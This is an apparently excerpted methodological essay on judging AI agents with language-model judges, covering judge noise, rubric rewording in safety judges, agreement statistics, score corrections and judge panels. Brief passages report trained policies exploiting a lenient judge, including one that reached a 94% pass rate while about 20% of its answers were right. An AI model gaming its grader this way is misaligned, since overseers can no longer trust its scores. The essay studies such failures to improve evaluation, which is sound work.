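The saved record should include tool calls and the end state as well as the conversation, and every judge should receive the same material. Otherwise a difference in evidence could look like a difference between judges.

### How often does the judge contradict itself?

A new judge will disagree with the old one on some episodes, but the old judge may also disagree with itself. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this kind of noise for 25 judges on 880 items. The judges checked facts, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and chose the better of two passages or responses. Each judge saw an item with the same instructions twice and also with reworded instructions. The effect of the wording is then

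$$\Delta = \text{agreement between wordings} - \text{agreement between identical runs}$$

This subtraction can mislead when a judge is very noisy. Claude Haiku 4.5, called directly, gave a summary the same coherence rating in 99.8% of identical runs and 79.2% of reworded ones, a drop of 20.6 points. Inside an agent program that sent it 50 items at a time, the figures were 68.4% and 56.0%, a drop of 12.4 points. The drop was smaller because Haiku's ratings already varied so much between identical runs that there was less agreement to lose, not because Haiku had become less sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where a judge's ratings agree across identical runs less than 90% of the time.

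Setting a judge model's temperature to zero is meant to make its output as predictable as possible, but its verdicts can still vary between identical runs. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, GPT-5.4-mini gave different verdicts in 6.8% of pairs of identical runs at that setting. Researchers should turn off caching, since reusing a stored answer makes any judge look perfectly consistent.

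A consistent judge can still be a bad one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on choosing the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the 17 judges they ran repeatedly, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it also favoured one position, changing its verdict on 18.9% of items in one benchmark and 36.7% in another when they swapped the order of the two answers.

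### Other judges and other cut-offs

Judges from the same company share training data and methods, so they may also share mistakes. The 25 judges in JudgeSense come from eight companies, with seven from a single company. When Bellibatlu and colleagues treated companies rather than judges as the independent units, the standard errors grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and two of the four tasks no longer showed a clear practical effect of wording. JudgeSense also cites a study by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much independent information as two.

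Three judges from three companies are a better test than ten from one, but even their agreement is limited evidence. In Zhou's training experiment, judges from three model families passed the same plausible mistakes. Where the task allows it, adding a program that checks the end state is useful because the program is less likely to share a language model's errors.

Once the raw scores exist, it takes little extra work to calculate each agent's pass rate at every cut-off and see where the order changes. A judge's apparent stability also depends on the cut-off. In JudgeSense, rewording reduced agreement on the five-point coherence scale by 18.1 points on average. Grouping the scores into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3) cut that loss to 7.4 points. This grouping hid changes from 5 to 4 but still counted changes from 4 to 3, and another cut-off would have hidden different changes.

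A researcher can also set each judge's cut-off so that all judges pass the same share of episodes overall. If two agents still swap ranks, a general difference in strictness can't be the reason. The judges must be rewarding different things, as in ProactBench, where three almost equally strict judges disagreed on the winner.

### Strict, lenient and reworded rubrics

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* contains the most thorough test of rubrics. Its judges read the record of an agent's episode and a safety rubric, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". The rubric has six criteria, including bans on sharing user data beyond what the user authorised and on taking a consequential action that the user did not verify. The researchers drew 500 episodes from two public collections and gave all of them to GPT-5.4-mini. Other judges received 200 to 300.

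The test is based on three principles:

- **A rewrite with the same meaning should not change the verdict.** The researchers restructured sentences, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree unanimously that each rewrite preserved six properties, including its scope, its exceptions and the severity it required.
- **A real change in strictness should change verdicts in the expected direction and in proportion.** The strict rubric uses phrases such as "must not" and tells the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient one uses phrases such as "should avoid" and leans towards "safe".
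- **Any remaining instability should fall on ambiguous episodes.** One of the collections has two human labels for each episode, from a strict and a lenient standard. An episode is ambiguous if they differ and clear if they match.

For the first principle, the researchers subtract the judge's own noise:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P(\text{verdict changes after a rewrite}) - P(\text{verdict changes in an identical run})$$

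The table gives the main results. The two middle columns show changes beyond the judge's own noise.

| Judge | Changed in identical runs | Moved exceptions | All same-meaning rewrites | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
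| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The judges clearly respond to strictness. Of the 516 verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient rubrics, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe".

Four of the five judges also changed verdicts when the rubric was reworded but kept its meaning, although the overall effect for GPT-5.4-mini was too small to distinguish from noise. In one episode, an agent republished public-health information, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek also judged the episode safe in all three runs with the original rubric, and again when the rubric's sentence structure was changed. When some words were replaced with synonyms, it judged the episode unsafe and cited copyright. The paper gives 9.1% as the largest effect of a same-meaning rewrite, but its results show 10.4% for Gemini after a change of sentence structure.

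For every judge in the paper, the change from strict to lenient altered at least three times as many verdicts as any same-meaning rewrite did. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to real and meaningless changes with comparable strength and can't tell them apart.

Some of the rewrites may also change the meaning slightly. The published example of a synonym rewrite replaces "private information" with "confidential data" and "authorization" with "consent". A careful judge could treat the new terms differently from the originals, even though the annotators accepted the rewrite.

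The study shows that a trivial edit to the rubric can make a judge stricter overall. When the researchers added irrelevant details such as version numbers, four judges changed a total of 43 verdicts, 35 of them from "safe" to "unsafe". That shift could be enough to move an agent across a fixed threshold. But the study did not compare agents, so it doesn't show how often rewording reverses a ranking.

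If agents change places in the ranking between a strict and a lenient rubric, both rankings may be correct, so the conclusion has to include the standard used. But if rewording the rubric without changing its meaning reorders the agents, the measurement is unreliable.

### The Judge Card and its score

The same researchers propose that every safety benchmark include a *Judge Card*. It records the judge's exact version, the test date, the rubric, the settings, the noise between identical runs and the results for each principle. It also reports answers that the software could not read. Gemini often returned such answers when given the rewritten rubrics. Counting all of them as changed verdicts would raise the share of its verdicts that changed under same-meaning rewrites from 7.6% to 26.6%.

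The card ends with a single score from 0 to 1:

$$\text{PIS} = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - 5\,\big[0.4\,\Delta + 0.3\,(1-R) + 0.3\,U\big]\Big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the effect of same-meaning rewrites, with negative values counted as zero. $R$ is the share of strict-to-lenient changes that go in the expected direction. $U$ is the share of all changes after a rewrite that occur on clear episodes after a same-meaning rewrite, which the researchers call unreasonable. GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.54, Claude Haiku 0.47 and DeepSeek 0.28. Gemini scores between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how one treats its malformed answers.

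The separate results are more useful than this score. The researchers chose the weights by judgement and the factor of 5 to put the worst result near zero, so a score of 0.70 has no meaning on its own. $R$ is almost 1 for every judge, so it does little to distinguish them. It also ignores whether the response was proportionate, which is half of the second principle.

$U$ is the bigger problem because it accounts for most of the points lost by nearly every judge. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdicts no more often after rewrites than in identical runs, so its changes could all be noise. But 31% of them fell on clear episodes after same-meaning rewrites, which alone lowers its score from 1 to 0.54. The share also depends on the choice of episodes. Half of GPT-5.4-mini's labelled episodes were clear, compared with two thirds for Claude and DeepSeek, which gave those two more opportunities for "unreasonable"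 changes.

The results also depend on the rubric. With a second safety rubric, the effect of same-meaning rewrites rose from 1.1% to 6.1% for GPT-5.4-mini and fell from 3.6% to 0.5% for Claude. A Judge Card for one rubric is therefore a poor guide to another. The score also does not measure accuracy, since a judge could make the same mistake under every wording.

### Why agreement and rank correlation reassure too easily

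Many evaluators skip these tests and report how often their judge agrees with people. Norman and colleagues found that this figure can look much better than Cohen's kappa, a stricter measure that discounts chance agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between two answers, their judges agreed with people about 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. A judge with 85% agreement typically had a kappa of about 0.48.

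They attribute the gap to chance, since a random choice among "A", "B" and "tie" would be right about a third of the time. But that level of chance would give a kappa of

$$\frac{0.85-0.33}{1-0.33}\approx 0.78$$

With 85% agreement, kappa would be 0.70 even if only two answers were possible and equally common. Ties probably explain much of the difference. The agreement figure covers only comparisons in which people had a clear preference, while kappa appears to include those they called ties.

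A judge's performance on one benchmark is also a weak predictor of its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which uses objectively correct answers. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least one benchmark of each type.

Neither agreement nor kappa shows which agent the disagreements affect. Suppose two judges grade 100 episodes from each of two agents. Both judges pass the same 60 of agent A's episodes. The first passes 55 of agent B's, and the second passes those 55 plus 20 more. The judges agree on 90% of all episodes, with a kappa of 0.79, but they rank the agents in opposite order.

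Low agreement can be just as misleading. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical guide from the UK AI Security Institute, simulated human and automated graders whose agreement was worse than chance. Most of the disagreement came from the human graders consistently giving higher scores. After the researchers removed each grader's average strictness, agreement rose substantially. A constant difference like this would not change the order of average scores.

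Rank correlation also hides reversals because it averages over the whole list. If the top two of ten agents swap places and the rest keep their order, the rank correlation is still 0.988. Yet anyone who used the ranking to choose the best agent would choose a different one.

### A model with an interaction term

A logistic model can separate a judge's general strictness from its treatment of particular agents. If agent $i$ attempts task $k$ and judge $j$ grades the episode, the log-odds of a pass are

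$$\log\frac{P(\text{pass})}{1-P(\text{pass})} = \mu + a_i + b_j + g_{ij} + u_k$$

The term $a_i$ is the agent's general level, $b_j$ is the judge's leniency and $u_k$ is the easiness of the task. The interaction $g_{ij}$ is the extra credit or penalty that this judge gives this agent. The gap between agents A and B under judge $j$ is then

$$(a_A - a_B) + (g_{Aj} - g_{Bj})$$

If all the interaction terms are zero, the gap is the same for every judge and the order can't change. The order reverses only if the interaction is large enough to change the sign of the gap.

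Suppose agent A passes 62% of its episodes and agent B passes 70% with one judge, while A passes 50% and B passes 42.5% with another. In log-odds, A trails B by 0.36 with the first judge and leads by 0.30 with the second. The interaction between agent and judge is therefore 0.66, and the agents' ranking reverses.

A smaller interaction can appear even if a judge makes the same errors on every agent. In the earlier example with equal error rates, A and B passed 62% and 55% with the ordinary judge, and 94.8% and 94.0% with the extremely permissive one. A's lead in log-odds falls from 0.29 to 0.15, which is an interaction even though A still ranks first and each judge treats both agents equally. Researchers should therefore report the gap under each judge as well as the interaction.

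Dubois and colleagues fit models of this kind to scores from 1 to 10. One of their examples tests whether a judge favours the model it was built on. A judge may score its own model above a rival because that model is better, so they use the interaction to measure whether the judge's gap between the two models is larger than another judge's. Their data are simulated, so the examples show how to use the method but are not evidence of how real judges behave.

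Under another suggested test, an effect is too small to matter if its whole interval lies within a narrow band around zero, often about ±0.18 in log-odds. Near a 50% pass rate, that is about 4.5 percentage points, which would be too wide for comparing two agents only three points apart.

A related family, *many-facet Rasch models*, comes from the study of human examiners. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses one for people and language models that score summaries from 1 to 5:

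$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}=c+1)}{P(\text{score}=c)} = \theta_i - \rho_j - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the summary, $\rho_j$ the judge's severity, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of the criterion and $\tau_c$ the difficulty of moving from score $c$ to the next one. With agents in place of summaries, the model gives a ranking that adjusts for each judge's severity.

But the model has no interaction term, so it assumes that each judge is equally severe with every agent, which a test of judge sensitivity needs to check. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that constant severity may be unrealistic when raters treat some subjects differently. *Rating the Raters* (2026) argues that researchers should treat poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the quality being measured, rather than simply adjust the model until it fits. When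 comparing agents, the most informative sign of poor fit would be a judge whose scores for one agent are consistently higher or lower than the model predicts.

In Sunkavalli's study of essay grading, the judges' general severity accounted for 16.7% of the variation in scores, and their different reactions to particular essays accounted for 14.3%. When judges grade agents, such reactions would matter mainly if they consistently favoured one agent.

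### How many episodes does the test need?

Interactions are hard to detect because they compare two uncertain gaps. An effect must be about 2.80 times its standard error (1.96 + 0.84) to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. Bellibatlu and colleagues use this rule to find the smallest effect they could have detected for each result. In 36 of the 87 results they interpret, the estimated effect was below this minimum, so those small estimates are not evidence that wording has little effect.

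The LegalSim comparison found an interaction of 0.18 with a standard error of 0.105, from 60 lawsuits for each policy and judge. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so the required number is

$$60\times\left(\frac{2.80\times0.105}{0.18}\right)^2\approx160$$

for each policy and judge. With only 60, a true interaction of 0.18 would have been detected about 40% of the time.

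Even 160 lawsuits may be too few. This pair was noticed because its ranking reversed, so chance probably exaggerated the effect. If the true interaction is half as large as the observed one, the test needs about 640 lawsuits for each policy and judge. Confirming a true five-point lead for the bandit under the permissive judge would take about 970.

A judge swap needs fewer episodes because both judges grade the same ones. For each episode, the researcher only has to record whether the second judge changed the verdict and in which direction. If the judges disagree on a share $q$ of each agent's episodes, the standard error of the interaction is at most

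$$\sqrt{\frac{2q}{n}}$$

with $n$ episodes per agent. Pairs of judges in the customer-support study disagreed on about 16% of episodes. At that rate, about 78 episodes per agent would be enough to detect an interaction of 0.18.

These calculations assume independent episodes, but repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A simple remedy is to resample whole tasks at random many times, keeping all the agents' attempts and all the judges' verdicts on each task together, and to recompute the gaps each time. The spread of the recomputed values gives an interval for each gap.

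### Reporting the reversals

For each pair of agents, the report should give the gap between their scores under each judge, with its interval. The order has survived if the same agent leads under every judge and no interval includes zero. It has reversed if one judge's interval lies entirely above zero and another's entirely below. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the report should not call the ranking robust.

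With many pairs, some intervals will exclude zero by chance. To deal with this when ranking the 12 essay judges by their agreement with human scores, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, removed it from the scores on the other half and checked whether the ranking changed. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed order.

Sunkavalli then shuffled the severity corrections among the judges many times and recorded the largest reversal in each shuffle. In 95% of shuffles, it was no more than 0.107 on the agreement scale. The largest reversal in the actual data was 0.029, so none of the 16 reversals was good evidence of a real change. The test could have missed real reversals smaller than about 0.11, so it doesn't show that the ranking was stable. Sunkavalli planned the test before collecting the data, which makes it less likely that the method was chosen to fit the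 outcome.

### When the judge is part of the environment

When the judge is part of the environment, its rulings change what happens next, so saved episodes can't be used to test a different judge. The agents have to run again with each judge, while the rule that scores the finished episodes stays the same.

Shared random seeds make this comparison more precise. Each agent should face the same cases, opponents and chance events under both judges, and the judges can also use the same random numbers to make their rulings. Suppose a permissive judge grants a motion with probability 0.65 and a strict one with probability 0.35. If each draws a random number independently, their rulings on the same motion will differ about 55% of the time. If both use the same random number between 0 and 1, and each grants the motion when the number is below its own probability, their rulings will differ only 30%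 of the time, and only because one judge is stricter.

The simulation should also use separate streams of random numbers for the judge, the opponent and other events, because with a single stream, one extra motion would change every later draw. Even with separate streams, episodes will diverge after the first different ruling, and many commercial language models don't let users fix the seed. Researchers should therefore also rerun the agents with the same judge to measure how much results vary by chance.

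When policies learn, the conclusion may also depend on which judge they trained with. A table of win rates for each pair of training and test judges can show whether it does. The win rates here are invented.

| Training judge | Tested with permissive judge | Tested with strict judge | Tested with unfamiliar judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
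| Both | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| None (hand-written rules) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Each column shows how the policies rank under one judge. The policy trained with the permissive judge ranks first under that judge and last under the strict one. The hand-written policy loses only two points under the strict judge, so the strict judge is not much harder in general. Most of the permissively trained policy's 25-point drop probably comes from behaviors that work only with a permissive judge.

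The last column shows whether what a policy learned carries over to other judges. In this table, the policy trained with both judges does well with each, but loses much of its advantage with an unfamiliar one. Badhe's results for PPO, which trained with both judges, would fill only two of the twelve cells.

Each training method also needs several training runs, because two runs with the same judge can produce different policies. Testing one trained policy on a thousand episodes would measure that policy precisely, but it would not show whether the training judge caused the policy's behaviour.

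## Can scores be corrected for a judge that is too strict or too lenient?

Anyone who knows how often a grader errs can work back from an agent's observed pass rate to its true success rate. The observed rate is $m = f + (t-f)\,p$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. To use it on agents, people label a sample of episodes and the judge grades the same sample. The share of true successes that the judge passes estimates $t$, and the share of true failures that it passes estimates $f$. The method works only for a judge that grades finished episodes, because a judge inside the environment changes $p$.

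### Each agent needs its own labels

In the earlier example, agent A truly succeeds in 60% of its episodes and agent B in 50%, but the judge gives A 0.62 and B 0.70 because it passes more of B's failures ($f=0.5$, against 0.2 for A, with $t=0.9$ for both). A's score corrects to

$$\frac{0.62-0.20}{0.90-0.20}=0.60$$

With A's error rates, B's score corrects to 0.71, and the worse agent still leads. With its own, it corrects to $(0.70-0.50)/(0.90-0.50)=0.50$.

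Using the same error rates, $t$ and $f$, for both agents would have failed for any pair of scores. The correction would only have divided the raw gap by $t-f$, which leaves the order unchanged for any judge with $t>f$.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses real answers to exam questions to show the problem. Mistral Large judged the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

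| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Maths (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction with each model's own | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

In biology, the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($t-f$ was 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38). Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made a wrong result look much stronger. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful.

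Fiedler recommends measuring $t-f$ for each model before sharing a correction between them, and treating a clear difference as a warning. But finding no clear difference is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In maths the two values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that chance could explain, yet the shared correction still indicated with confidence that Qwen was ahead when it wasn't.

An agent also needs new labels after retraining. In Zhou's training experiment, correcting the trained model's 94% pass rate with the error rates from before training ($f=0.65$, $t-f=0.31$) would leave it at 94%, although only about 20% of the model's answers were right.

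Replacing the judge takes less work because the human labels describe the episodes and can be reused. The new judge only has to grade the labelled episodes to get its own $t$ and $f$. Converting the old judge's scores to the new scale is not enough, because a single conversion cannot correct for a change in ranking between the two judges.

### When the correction is worse than no judge

The corrected score is less certain than the raw one, because $t$ and $f$ are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

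$$\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0}+p^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{n_1}\right]$$

where the judge has graded $n$ episodes, and people have labelled $n_0$ true failures and $n_1$ true successes. The three terms in the brackets come from the uncertainty in $m$, $f$ and $t$. Everything is divided by $(t-f)^2$, so the standard error grows without limit as $t$ approaches $f$.

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 episodes from each agent and people label a random 200 more. The standard error is then 4.1 percentage points for A and 8.1 for B. With the extremely permissive judge from the earlier table ($t=0.98$, $f=0.90$), the standard error for A would be about 21 points, and its 95% interval would run from about 18% to 100%.

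Someone with 200 labelled episodes could also ignore the judge and report the share that people marked as successful. That share has a standard error of 3.5 points for either agent, which is lower than the corrected score's in both cases. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worth using. If the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures and can grade unlimited episodes, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time even under the most favourable conditions. At 90% accuracy, the correction is worth using only if the agent's true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they assessed this way was accurate enough on votes from Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

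The correction can also make a correct ranking wrong. Lee and colleagues ranked six chat models by win rate and counted how often, over 100 random splits of the data, the result matched the human ranking exactly. When labels covered 10% of the data, the correction raised the rate of exact matches from 0% to 37% with Gemini-3-Flash as judge, but lowered it from 86% to 46% with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts had needed little correction, and correcting them mostly added noise. With 40% of the data labelled, the correction improved GPT-4.1's rate too, from 61% with the raw verdicts to 75%.

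### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method makes better use of the same labels. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for the luck of the sample:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(m - m_L)$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the share of labelled episodes that people passed, $m_L$ is the share of them that the judge passed, and $m$ is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled episodes. Suppose people pass 48% of B's labelled episodes, while the judge passes 67% of them and 70% of the rest. B probably did slightly worse on the labelled episodes by chance, so the estimate should be slightly above 48%. With $\lambda=0.5$, it is 49.5%.

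In the original method $\lambda$ is 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise, which Fiedler gives as roughly

$$\lambda \approx \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{m(1-m)}$$

This is about 0.71 for A and 0.48 for B. If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction would become unstable.

The next table compares the methods on the two agents, again with 200 labelled episodes and 1,000 others for each agent. The last column gives the number of labels per agent needed for an 80% chance of detecting A's ten-point lead, if the judge can grade unlimited episodes. All figures follow from the formulas above.

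| Method | Standard error, A | Standard error, B | Standard error of the gap | Labels needed per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, own error rates | 4.1 points | 8.1 points | 9.1 points | about 1,020 |
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | about 380 |
| PPI++ | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 | about 250 |

So even the best method saves only about a third of the labelling here, because the judge is poor at grading B.

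Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled episodes are a fair sample of the same agent's work, but not that the judge makes the same errors on every agent or task. Suppose people label only A's harder tasks, where it succeeds 40% of the time and the judge passes 48%. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is $0.40+(0.62-0.48)=0.54$, which is too low. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give the correct 0.60, as long as the judge's error rates were the same on hard and easy tasks. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But PPI++ is the better default for comparing agents, because an evaluator can usually draw each agent's labelled episodes at random but can't ensure that the judge's error rates are equal.

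The correction can still be wrong. In Fiedler's maths comparison, it put Gemma's lead at −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true value. In biology, it got the direction right but overestimated the gap, at +14.9 points, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. Those four estimates probably share some labels, so the misses may reflect a single unlucky sample.

### Subtracting a judge's severity

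When a judge gives scores rather than verdicts, a simpler remedy is to measure how far its average is from the human average and subtract the difference from each score. Many-facet models make a more elaborate version of this correction. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the order of the averages, so the correction is mainly useful when scores are compared with a fixed threshold.

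Sunkavalli tested this correction on the Portuguese essays. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, one severe judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, failed 56% of all the essays when the human reference had passed them. An adjustment based on 100 human-scored essays cut that share to 10%, but the share that Nova Lite passed and the human reference failed rose from 1% to 16%. The two still disagreed on about a quarter of the essays. Across all the judges, adjusting with only ten human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167, and using a hundred reduced it only a little further, to 160.

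A single number can't correct the rest of the error, because judges disagree about particular essays and their severity isn't constant. On two of four sets of English essays, all 11 judges tested were harsher on good essays than on weak ones. On another set, the pattern was reversed.

An adjustment of this kind also produced the 16 reversals in Sunkavalli's ranking of judges, none distinguishable from chance. The order could change there because the ranking measured agreement with human scores, which depends on a judge's severity. The best five judges were only 0.031 apart, far below the threshold of 0.107, so the test had little chance of confirming even a complete reshuffle among them. It could have detected only a reversal of about half the distance between the best judge and the worst.

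### Panels of judges

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority verdict is still right only 80% of the time.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found something close to the second case. It compared three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning. The judges graded nine sets of material with human labels, including chemistry answers, dialogues and learners' essays. The median verdict of the three language models never beat the most accurate of the four judges. It tied on one set and was significantly worse on three.

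The largest deficit, 12.8 points, was on the learners' essays. People gave 36% of those essays' ratings in the top two of five levels, while no judge in this comparison gave more than 4.2% in those levels. Combining judges that are all too strict produces a panel that is also too strict, and only human labels can reveal this.

The language models also shared most of Jev's most confident mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's 84 most confident errors on the seven sets with rating scales. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these items, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. The median model repeated 82 of the 84 errors.

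But this comparison puts panels at a disadvantage, because the best single judge is known only after the results are in. Someone who doesn't know in advance which judge is best should compare the panel with a typical one. The published accuracies imply that the panel's median beat the average of the three language models on seven of the nine sets, roughly tied on one and lost on the learners' essays. Rao and Callison-Burch also cite a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, which found that panels of smaller judges from different companies can reduce bias.

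ProactBench illustrates that last benefit. Its three judges disagreed on the winner, but their average scores were 64.2 for GPT-5.5 and 63.8 for Qwen3.5-397B. That is effectively a tie, which is a fairer summary than any one judge's winner. The average may still favor GPT-5.5 slightly, because one of the judges came from its maker and none came from Qwen's.

A panel has its own $t$ and $f$ for each agent, so an evaluator can correct the panel's verdicts the same way as a single judge's.

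### When people disagree about the line

All of these corrections assume the human label is correct, but on sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when more than one verdict is reasonable in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They call this *rating indeterminacy* in the NeurIPS version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. A rater who thinks both "pass" and "fail" are defensible usually has to choose one, and people and automated judges may tend to choose differently.

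How raters treat borderline episodes can decide a ranking. Suppose agent A has 50 clear successes, 20 borderline episodes and 30 clear failures, and agent B has 58, 2 and 40. B leads 58 to 50 if raters fail every borderline episode, but A leads 70 to 60 if they pass them all. With enough labels, a correction would reproduce the ranking of whichever raters supplied them.

Guerdan and colleagues describe the ratings on an item as

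$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ gives the share of raters who would accept each set of verdicts (only "pass", only "fail", or both), $E$ adds careless mistakes, and $F$ describes how raters choose when they accept more than one. They prove that even without careless mistakes, nobody can recover $\theta$ from the forced choices $O$ alone. Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not help with this. Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, since it takes each forced choice as correct.

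Their case study shows how this could mislead someone choosing a judge. Five language models rated the toxicity of online comments, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the raters' majority verdicts. Guerdan and colleagues then assumed that 30% of the ratings other than "toxic" came from people who would also have accepted "toxic". On that assumption, Sonnet's decisions about whether to remove a comment matched the raters' 55% of the time, compared with 84% for the best judge. The 30% is a guess, because the raters weren't asked whether they would also have accepted another answer. When the assumed figure was 20% or lower, Sonnet was still the best choice.

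The remedy is to ask raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable, or to give them a "maybe" option for cases that could go either way. In simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. With labels like these, an evaluator could report scores of 50% to 70% for agent A and 58% to 60% for agent B, and let whoever will use the agent decide where to set the line between pass and fail.
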